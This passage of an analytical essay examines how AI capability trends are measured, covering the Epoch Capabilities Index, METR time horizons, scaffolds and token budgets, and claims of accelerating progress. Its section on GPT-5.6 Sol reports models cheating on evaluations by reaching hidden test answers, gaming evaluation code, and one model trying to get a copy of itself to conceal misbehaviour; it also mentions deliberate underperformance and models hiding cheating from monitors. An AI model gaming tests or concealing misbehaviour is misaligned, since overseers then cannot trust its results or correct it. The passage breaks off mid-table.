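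Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly small problem, because any reasonable curve gives a similar overall picture. A bigger problem is that the formula assumes every benchmark has the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Suppose progress slows, but each new benchmark, designed to challenge the models of its time, separates models over a narrower range of capability. Models could then still go from 20% to 80% on each new benchmark as quickly as before. The formula can account for this by fitting steeper curves to the new benchmarks, so that the same rise in score counts as fewer units of capability, but only if the curves really have the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

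The objection is sound, though overlapping benchmarks offer some protection. If one benchmark had an unusual curve, its results would disagree with those of others covering the same range, and the slope would have varied more across the random selections. This check would not have revealed a distortion that grew gradually with difficulty, because each benchmark would still agree with others of similar difficulty.

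Schools have had the same trouble with vertical scaling, which joins the tests of successive school years to measure how much children improve. Lewis reports that children's improvement seems to speed up or slow down with age depending on the method used, and that there is little in the data to show which is right. Tests for people can also draw on hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, whereas the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

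An old model's index value can also change when Epoch AI adds new results, because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together. An early version of the index used 1,123 scores for 147 models on 39 benchmarks. The next table compares that version with the somewhat later fit by Ho and colleagues, converted to the same scale.

| Model | Early ECI | Ho and colleagues, converted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 125.1 |
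| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 136.5 |
| o1 (high) | 140.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | 146.4 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.4 |

Most models moved by less than a point, but o3 gained two. xAI's Grok 4 was clearly ahead of o3 in the first fit but tied with it in the second. More recently, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 in September 2026 to 166 in October. Two points equal about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, so these revisions hardly affect a trend over several years, but they can change which model leads and by how much.

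### More than one kind of ability

The ECI gives each model a single number, but a model can be good at programming and poor at interpreting images. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their estimated capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

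The case for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Some of this correlation comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so two benchmarks that cover a long period will correlate even if they test unrelated skills.

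Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first and accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to many different benchmarks, as expected if it reflects a general capability. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using similar models, which may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

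A strong first component may reflect one underlying ability that improves performance on every benchmark, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics. Both explanations fit past scores equally well, but if the abilities are separate, the future slope of the ECI depends on developers continuing to work on all of them.

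Scores can differ enough across abilities to change the order of the best models. In September 2026, Barry and Jaeho Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On an index made only from software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics index, six points above its software score, which is equivalent to about five months of progress.

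Researchers outside Epoch AI have built a version of the index that gives each model four ability scores instead of one. The four roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. They also included human test-takers, and no single scale of difficulty fits both people and models. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and struggle with the puzzles.

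The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did, which is good evidence that one dimension leaves something out. It is weaker evidence for those particular four abilities, because only 6% of the possible scores existed and repeated runs of the program found different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions. One was that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human test-takers differently from the other six.

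Despite these findings, a single index is still useful for summarizing long-term progress, because models have improved in most areas and a weighted average of their scores has therefore risen too. It is much less useful for comparing two models released in the same year, which may differ mostly in the kind of work they do well.

The index's slope can also change with the mix of benchmarks. Suppose models gain 16 points a year in programming and 8 in vision. An index that weights the two equally rises by 12 points a year. If many new programming benchmarks then raise programming's share of the weight to three quarters, the index rises by 14 points a year, although progress in each area is unchanged. As with the mix of tasks in METR's suite, that change would be a suite artifact.

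### Is the index "saturation-proof"?

Epoch AI used this phrase when it launched the index in 2025, explaining that the index allows comparisons even as individual benchmarks saturate. That narrower claim is true, because harder benchmarks determine the positions of the best models while saturated ones still help place weaker models. The scale has no maximum, so the trend line doesn't have to flatten.

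But the index works only as long as someone keeps making harder benchmarks. If a model scored close to 100% on all of them, the results would show only a minimum for its capability, as METR's results did for Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI now gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would have no ECI.

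Index scores are also least certain where they depend on newly added benchmarks. Most models at first score close to zero on a hard benchmark, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate its difficulty. The first model to do well on it could then get too high an index score until results from other models correct the error.

New and old benchmarks also need enough tested models in common. In the data behind the four-ability version, nobody had run the main older question-answering tests on any model released after mid-2024. GPT-4 is therefore linked to the newest models mostly through the models and benchmarks that came between them, and errors in those links add up. Running old models on new benchmarks of medium difficulty would link them more directly.

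## Changes in scoring, agent software and test conditions

A trend line can shift even when the tasks stay the same, because a model's time horizon also depends on what counts as a pass, which program runs the model and how much computation it may use. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same attempts gave a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored them.

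### One set of attempts, three horizons

METR (2026) ran Sol on TH1.1 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Sol sometimes obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
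|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | far outside the suite's reliable range |

The standard rule follows from the definition, since getting around a task doesn't show that a model can do the work. Discarding the attempts, which sounds more neutral, left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

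METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. That is a reasonable way to judge the risk from one model, but a result that METR interprets using the trend can't also be used to test that trend.

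Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol, at 11.3 hours, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. The TH1.1 trend since 2023, extended from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, predicts about 25 hours for late June. The same attempts therefore put Sol about one doubling below the trend line if cheating counts as failure, and more than three doublings above it if cheating counts as success.

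### Why the choice matters more near the ceiling

Suppose a suite has ten tasks at each of seven lengths, doubling from 15 minutes to 16 hours. For simplicity, every task has the same weight and the steepness β is fixed at 1. The best-fitting horizon is then the one at which the predicted number of passes equals the actual number. A model with a one-hour horizon passes about 27 of the 70 tasks, and a model with a 12-hour horizon passes about 55. The following table shows what happens if some of their failures were cheating attempts that the scorer now counts as passes.

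| Failures changed to passes | Weaker model's horizon | Stronger model's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| 4 | 1.4 hours | 19 hours |
| 8 | 2 hours | 35 hours |
| 12 | 2.7 hours | 95 hours |

Changing twelve results from fail to pass adds about 1.4 doublings to the weaker model's horizon and 3 to the stronger model's. The curve already predicts that the stronger model will pass nearly all the short tasks, so almost all the extra passes must come from higher predicted success on the few long ones. Each further pass therefore requires a larger increase in the horizon. Long tasks make up an even smaller share of METR's real suite than of this example. METR also estimates the curve's slope, β, and extra passes on the longest tasks flatten the curve, which can lengthen the horizon further.

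A similar but smaller gap may have appeared earlier in the year. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count. The site labels the article as AI-generated, so the figures are tentative. If they are right, counting exploits added 1.2 doublings to the horizon for GPT-5.4 and at least 4.6 for Sol. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the horizon doubled once under the standard rule and more than four times when exploits counted. The ceiling would have widened the gap even at a constant rate of cheating, so the increase doesn't show that Sol cheated four times as often.

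### How a rising cheating rate bends the line

Suppose a model cheats on a share c of its attempts at every length, regardless of whether it could have solved the task honestly. If its honest chance of success is p, it passes (1 − c)p of its attempts when cheating counts as failure, and c + (1 − c)p when cheating counts as success. Setting each expression to one half and using METR's curve gives

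measured horizon = h × (1 − 2c)^(1/β) if cheating counts as failure

measured horizon = h ÷ (1 − 2c)^(1/β) if cheating counts as success

Here h is the horizon the model would have if it never cheated. With a β of 0.6, a cheating rate of 10% changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.5, 20% by about 2.3, and 30% by about 4.6. If every model cheated at the same rate and had the same β, the line would move up or down but keep its slope. A rising rate changes the slope, and even a steady rise makes the line curve because the factor grows faster than the rate.

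For example, if the honest horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year. If the cheating rate rises from zero to 20% over that year, counting cheating as failure removes about 1.2 doublings and gives a doubling time of 6.8 months. Counting it as success adds about 1.2 doublings and gives 2.8 months.

The strict rule is accurate if models cheat only on tasks they would otherwise fail, but they seem likely to cheat at least sometimes on tasks they could have solved. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore understate what Sol can do, and there is no good way to tell by how much from the attempts themselves. METR adds that the agent's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The rate could therefore change between evaluations even if the model stays the same.

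The measured rate also depends on how well METR detects cheating. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several people review them before finalizing the scores. Its progress report for December to February mentions better automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Unless METR also rechecks old attempts, better detection under the strict rule lowers the horizons of new models but not those of old ones, which would make the trend line too flat. If newer models become better at hiding their cheating, the trend line would instead be too steep. This is a real possibility, because METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

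### Agent software and budgets

METR mostly uses two scaffolds, which are programs that carry out a model's commands. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. Triframe runs several copies of the model before each step. One advises on strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

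In February 2026 METR (2026) tested the common suspicion that these general-purpose programs hold models back compared with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into. It found no statistically significant difference for either of the two models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%.

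One reason may be that people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas agents working on METR's tasks have no user to consult. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes used up its limited queries by running a script that did not print the answers. METR's adapted versions of the two products also had minor problems. At first, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and METR had to re-score them.

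The comparison is good evidence that the choice of scaffold did not greatly distort the level of these two horizons. It is much weaker evidence about the slope, because GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 came out less than four months apart. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model after trying it on a small separate set of tasks. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so this choice makes some difference. If METR has more scaffolds to choose from for new models than it had for old ones, the trend line will include some progress in scaffolds.

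A budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, limits how long an agent can work. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. To see whether a budget is too small, METR plots the score the agent would have had at each level of token use, counting unfinished attempts as failures. A score that is still rising at the limit suggests that more tokens would help. The plot for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens and found that the preliminary horizon barely changed.

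The number of attempts matters less, as long as METR averages the results. A model that passes a task one time in five has an expected score of 20% whether it makes six attempts or eight. If a single success counted as a pass, it would pass 74% of the time with six independent attempts and 83% with eight. A trend line that mixed averages with best-of-several scores would be misleading.

METR also replaced Vivaria, its own framework for running tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the TH1.1 tasks, the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 rose by about a tenth of a doubling or less after the switch, far less than the effect of scoring Sol's cheating differently.

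### A false drop in reading scores

Changes in test conditions caused a well-known anomaly in American reading scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of students aged 9, 13 and 17. In 1986, reading scores seemed to have fallen steeply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. Rothman (1988) reports in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP's director found the drops "unbelievable". Scores in other subjects looked normal, and officials who checked with other testing programs found no similar decline.

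In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the anomaly. They suspected NAEP's changes to its procedures, but could not estimate the effect from the existing data. Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that a government panel found students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak students had also widened, and the panel thought the new conditions might have hurt weaker students most. In an AI evaluation, a change that affected weak and strong models differently would alter the slope of the trend line.

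In 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of students, to separate changes in the students from changes in the test. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analyzed the results. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the analysis concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had recovered by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) likewise attributes the drop partly to changes in the order and context of the questions.

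Zwick and Beaton's team wrote that the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again left 1986 out of its published trend. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading researcher on the government panel, had argued that the decline was real and that a move away from phonics might have contributed to it. The small decline that remained is compatible with her view, but changes in teaching cannot easily explain a recovery within two years.

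The 1990 analysis ended with the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP had already split the assessment in two after the trouble with the 1986 test, as Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. One test kept the same booklets and procedures to track long-term trends, and the other could change with the curriculum. When NAEP updated the long-term test in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures in parallel. The results differed by only a few points, according to Haertel's *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016), so NAEP could continue the trend line on the same scale.

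### What re-running old models can settle

AI evaluators can retest an old model unchanged, whereas NAEP could not retest the nine-year-olds of 1984 at the same age. METR can therefore run an old and a new model under both the old and the new conditions to see whether the change in conditions affects only the trend line's level or also its slope. This works for changes to scaffolds, prompts, time limits, token budgets and testing frameworks, as long as the old model is still available.

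Even a clean comparison can leave open what the trend should measure. An old model might gain nothing from a budget of 32 million tokens because it loses track of its work long before using them all, while a new one keeps improving. The larger budget would make the trend line steeper, but the ability to use it is a real difference between the models. The same is true of a scaffold designed around newer models. METR could publish one line with fixed conditions and another with the best conditions for each model, since the two lines would measure different things.

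METR can rescore old runs without repeating them if it has kept the records. It can apply today's monitors to those runs and publish two time horizons for each model, one counting cheating as failure and the other counting it as success. To measure what a model can do without cheating, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the model again. It would also need to run older models on the repaired tasks, because some of those models may have used the same loopholes.

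Re-running old models can't show whether a new model is hiding its cheating or deliberately underperforming. It also can't recreate the conditions of an evaluation that depended on special access. For example, OpenAI let METR read Sol's unedited reasoning, which may have made Sol's cheating easier to spot than cheating by models tested without that access.

It also can't show whether a task has become easier because its solution has spread. Kolen recounts Zwick's example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used from 1978 to 1988. More students got it right over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because they had become better at science. An AI task can likewise become easier if its solution, or a close variant, enters the training data. The old model would still fail it and the new one would pass, just as they would if the new model were more capable.

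## Testing claims that progress has sped up

In March 2025 METR estimated that the frontier time horizon was doubling every seven months. By November 2026 the estimate was 3.6 months. The two estimates come from different periods, models and task suites, so comparing them isn't enough to show that progress has almost doubled in speed. If progress has sped up, the doubling time should also shorten when the suite stays the same.

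### From seven months to 3.6

The claim is as old as the trend line. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report already noted that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, later reckoned about 135 days for 2025. *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for models released since 2024, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate. The main estimates from METR's suites are:

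| Doubling time | Published | Models | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | March 2025 | since 2019 | TH1.0 |
| 104 days | March 2025 | 2024 only | TH1.0 |
| 196 days | January 2026 | since 2019 | TH1.0 |
| 165 days | January 2026 | since 2023 | TH1.0 |
| 109 days | January 2026 | since 2024 | TH1.0 |
| 131 days | January 2026 | since 2023 | TH1.1 |
| 89 days | January 2026 | since 2024 | TH1.1 |
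| about 110 days | November 2026 | up to GPT-6 Astra | TH2 |

The long-run doubling time estimated on TH1.0 fell from 212 to 196 days when METR added the 2025 models. The suite and the starting year stayed the same, so the newer models must have been above the old trend line. But an average over more than six years hardly shows when the pace changed. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 nearly halves the estimated doubling time on the same suite.

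### Four explanations for a steeper line

The trend line could have become steeper because METR lowered its horizon estimates for early models, because someone chose a convenient starting date, because equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty, or because progress really sped up.

METR did lower GPT-4's horizon when it extended its suite, and this tilted the line. To test whether the revision also created the speed-up, we can compare two periods on each suite separately:

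| Period | Doubling time on TH1.0 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2023 to February 2025) | 211 days | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 115 days | 113 days |
| **Increase in pace** | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Both suites show faster growth in 2025, so the revision didn't create it. The revision made the speed-up look smaller, because lowering GPT-4's horizon raises measured growth in the earlier period. The comparison is rough, since it depends on three models. If Opus 4.5's horizon were overestimated by half a doubling, the speed-up on TH1.1 would be only 1.2 times.

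Because measured horizons are noisy, a trend fitted to a short period depends heavily on its starting date. Suppose the horizon really doubles every seven months, and each measurement typically misses the trend by half a doubling. With six models spread evenly over one year, the central 95% of fitted doubling times would run from about 4 to 22 months. With twelve models over six years, that range would narrow to between 6.4 and 7.7 months. Someone who tries several starting dates and reports the steepest line will therefore often find a speed-up that isn't there. A fair test uses a starting date chosen for an independent reason, such as the release of the first reasoning models, or checks whether the steeper line predicts the horizons of models released later.

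The use of time as the unit is a more interesting possible explanation for the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small improvement in a model adds many minutes to its horizon. Frontier models were crossing this range when the trend line steepened. GPT-4o had a horizon of 6 to 9 minutes in May 2024, depending on the suite, and by February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour.

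But GPT-4 was already in the flat stretch, between 2 and 30 minutes, in March 2023, and the frontier horizon rose by less than one doubling over the next 14 months, so the stretch can't explain both that slow period and the fast one. If it had caused the speed-up, growth should also have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, but the horizon kept doubling every four months or so through 2025. Correcting for the flat stretch by counting each doubling within it as half a step would raise the increase in pace on TH1.1 from 1.5 times to about 2.5. The flat stretch could still have exaggerated earlier progress, when models first entered it.

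A similar problem may exist for the longest tasks. Cotra argues that a one-hour task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project usually consists of smaller pieces. If so, a model that can do 80-hour tasks might also manage much longer projects by dividing them up, and its horizon would rise sharply without much gain in ability. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Plotting recent models on that measure would show whether the line steepens only because long projects are easy to divide.

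If progress really sped up, the change should also appear on scales that don't use human time. Epoch AI found that its Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use human time, grew 90% faster from April 2024, and that METR's time horizon, which does, grew 40% faster from October 2024. Measuring in human time therefore can't fully explain the speed-up. However, both measures emphasize the programming and mathematics that developers train for, so they are not fully independent.

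To test for acceleration, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to models released up to a certain point. It measured how well each curve predicted the models of the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. So that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress, Epoch AI also ran the test on daily values interpolated between releases.

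On the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. An index based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

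This is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024 in work that developers can grade automatically, but weaker evidence about the exact rate, because several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

### How well a program can find a break

Choosing the date of a speed-up by eye invites the very error that a test should catch. Ho and colleagues therefore let a program choose it, and they tried the method on simulated data in which they knew the truth:

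1. They generated models with random release dates, 600 over ten years in one example. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, as in the real data, until a set date such as the start of 2027, and then by a multiple of that rate. They also added random noise of about 0.05 units, roughly a month's progress.
2. They generated 30 benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the old pace.
3. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, using the same logistic formula as the index, and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%.
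4. They fitted the index to these scores without using the true capabilities.
5. They fitted two connected straight lines to the estimated capabilities of the frontier models, with the program choosing where the lines meet. If the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio, the speed-up counted as detected.

When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, and fourfold and eightfold accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long on average.

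Smaller accelerations are harder to detect because the frontier rises above the old trend line more slowly. Three months after the pace doubles, the frontier is about 0.14 units above the old line, nearly three times the noise in a single model. If the pace rises by only 30%, the same gap takes ten months to develop. Ho and colleagues reported no detection times for accelerations that small.

The method's weakness is that it often raises false alarms. When the simulated data contained no speed-up, the program still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the program caught every real speed-up, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 20% estimate of the chance of a speed-up to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating alarms as a reason to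 investigate.

The simulation is also more favourable than real conditions because its scores follow the index's formula exactly. Its false-alarm rate therefore doesn't include errors from faulty questions or from benchmarks whose curves have a different shape.

On the real data, the program placed the break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set for detecting a speed-up, so the best-known speed-up in the field didn't count as detected.

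The date of the break is also odd, because it falls about five months before reasoning models arrived. The method may have caused this, because it fits two lines that have to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. If capability jumps and then also grows faster, the later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one before the jump happened. With these two slopes, a jump of 0.14 units, or about three points on the ECI, would move the break back by five months. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning models allow such a jump, which may be one reason they predicted so well.

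### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more recent claim is that progress at one company, Anthropic, sped up again in late 2025. METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to internal data. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the models' scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

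METR also judged, more broadly, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Commentators often quote that range, which applies to the overall judgement and not to the index.

The index, AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the same kind of statistical model but combines internal benchmarks with public ones, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version has more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics matters more at the top of Epoch AI's. A speed-up on AECI may therefore partly reflect faster progress in the skills that Anthropic works on most.

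Outsiders can't check how well the internal benchmarks are linked to the public ones. Presumably Anthropic has run few models besides its own on the internal benchmarks, so little data would connect the two sets. The link would be weakest at the top of the scale, where the public benchmarks are nearly saturated and the internal ones have to distinguish the newest models. An error there would change the slope at the end of the trend line, where METR found the acceleration.

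Unreleased models also affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no other change in pace. Recent internal models make that explanation less plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

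dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same models, in which case they add little independent evidence. There is also a possible problem with dates. A company has its models for some time before release, so if unreleased models appear only at the recent end of the line, the line reaches their scores early. A head start of one month over a year would make the recent slope about 9% too steep, unless METR allowed for it.

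The choice of companies affects the estimate even more. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. After the assessment appeared, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 speed-up in the ECI came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, and their pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale training on reasoning problems, and the industry as a whole didn't speed up twice.

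A late switch to a known method would explain the lower figure for all companies, and is a good reason not to multiply the two speed-ups together. METR says Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth could have inflated the result. The rival explanation is that AI now does much of the research. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether the pace will keep rising, as it should if AI is doing the research, or hold steady at a higher level, as it should after a late switch.

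METR may have had better evidence. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons. According to METR, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this was to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what was missing. Readers can examine only the index, the weaker part of the case, and have to take the broader judgement largely on trust.

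The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In August Anthropic publicly described AI's effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator in the private version of the same document. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even rule out 1.5.

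Small differences also lead to larger differences in the conclusions people draw from them. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Better training methods are only one contributor to progress, so they must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Researchers' labour is only one contributor to better methods, so it must have sped up even more. In Cotra's simple model, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods.

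If methods and computing power contributed equally to past progress, and only methods sped up, then doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve three times as fast, which requires nine times as much labour. An overall speed-up of 1.4 times requires only 3.2 times as much labour. METR's extremes, speed-ups of 1.1 and 2.9 times, require 1.4 and 23 times as much labour, respectively.

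### Pretraining loss as evidence without tasks

Pretraining loss avoids many of these difficulties because it needs no task suite. Developers train a language model to predict text before they train it to follow instructions or solve problems. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each next piece of text. A lower loss means better predictions. Nobody has to estimate how long tasks take humans or set a pass mark, and every model can predict the same text.

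In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected lines to the results, with the loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability the models gave to the correct text rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. The ratio between the two slopes ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on the fit, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

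Even the low end of that range is a large change, and neither a shift in the mix of tasks nor a ceiling can explain it. But loss measures only the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example of capability rising while loss stays about the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are points on the ECI, the gap is about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates the size of this effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, the ECI still rose 52% as fast as it did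 at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). About half of their progress would therefore not show up in the loss, although companies' private models may differ.

Loss can therefore fail to reflect a speed-up, as apparently happened in 2024, or show one that has little effect on what models can do. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's own combined scale, shows a break matching the one in the loss. Three METR researchers suggested in a preliminary note that models also differ in how well they use additional output, for example by reasoning for longer. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way during some periods and mainly in prediction during others, in which case the loss trend could bend while capability rose steadily.

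gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a more ordinary explanation for the bend itself. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. The unusually flat early line would then account for much of the sevenfold ratio. Anthropic's loss gives this some support. It also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, and Techkoll relays METR's remark that Anthropic's loss had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so their curves can't be compared directly.

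The loss data make it very likely that OpenAI's pretraining really changed. They don't confirm METR's estimate for Anthropic, which uses a different measure and puts the break four months earlier.

### What Cotra's forecast could confirm

A forecast avoids the problem of choosing a starting date afterwards, but someone still has to measure the result. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, the guess was more than 100 hours, as if progress had sped up within weeks.

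METR's existing trends suggest another explanation. The next table extends each trend at a constant pace from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in November 2025.

| Trend | Early February 2026 | End of 2026 |
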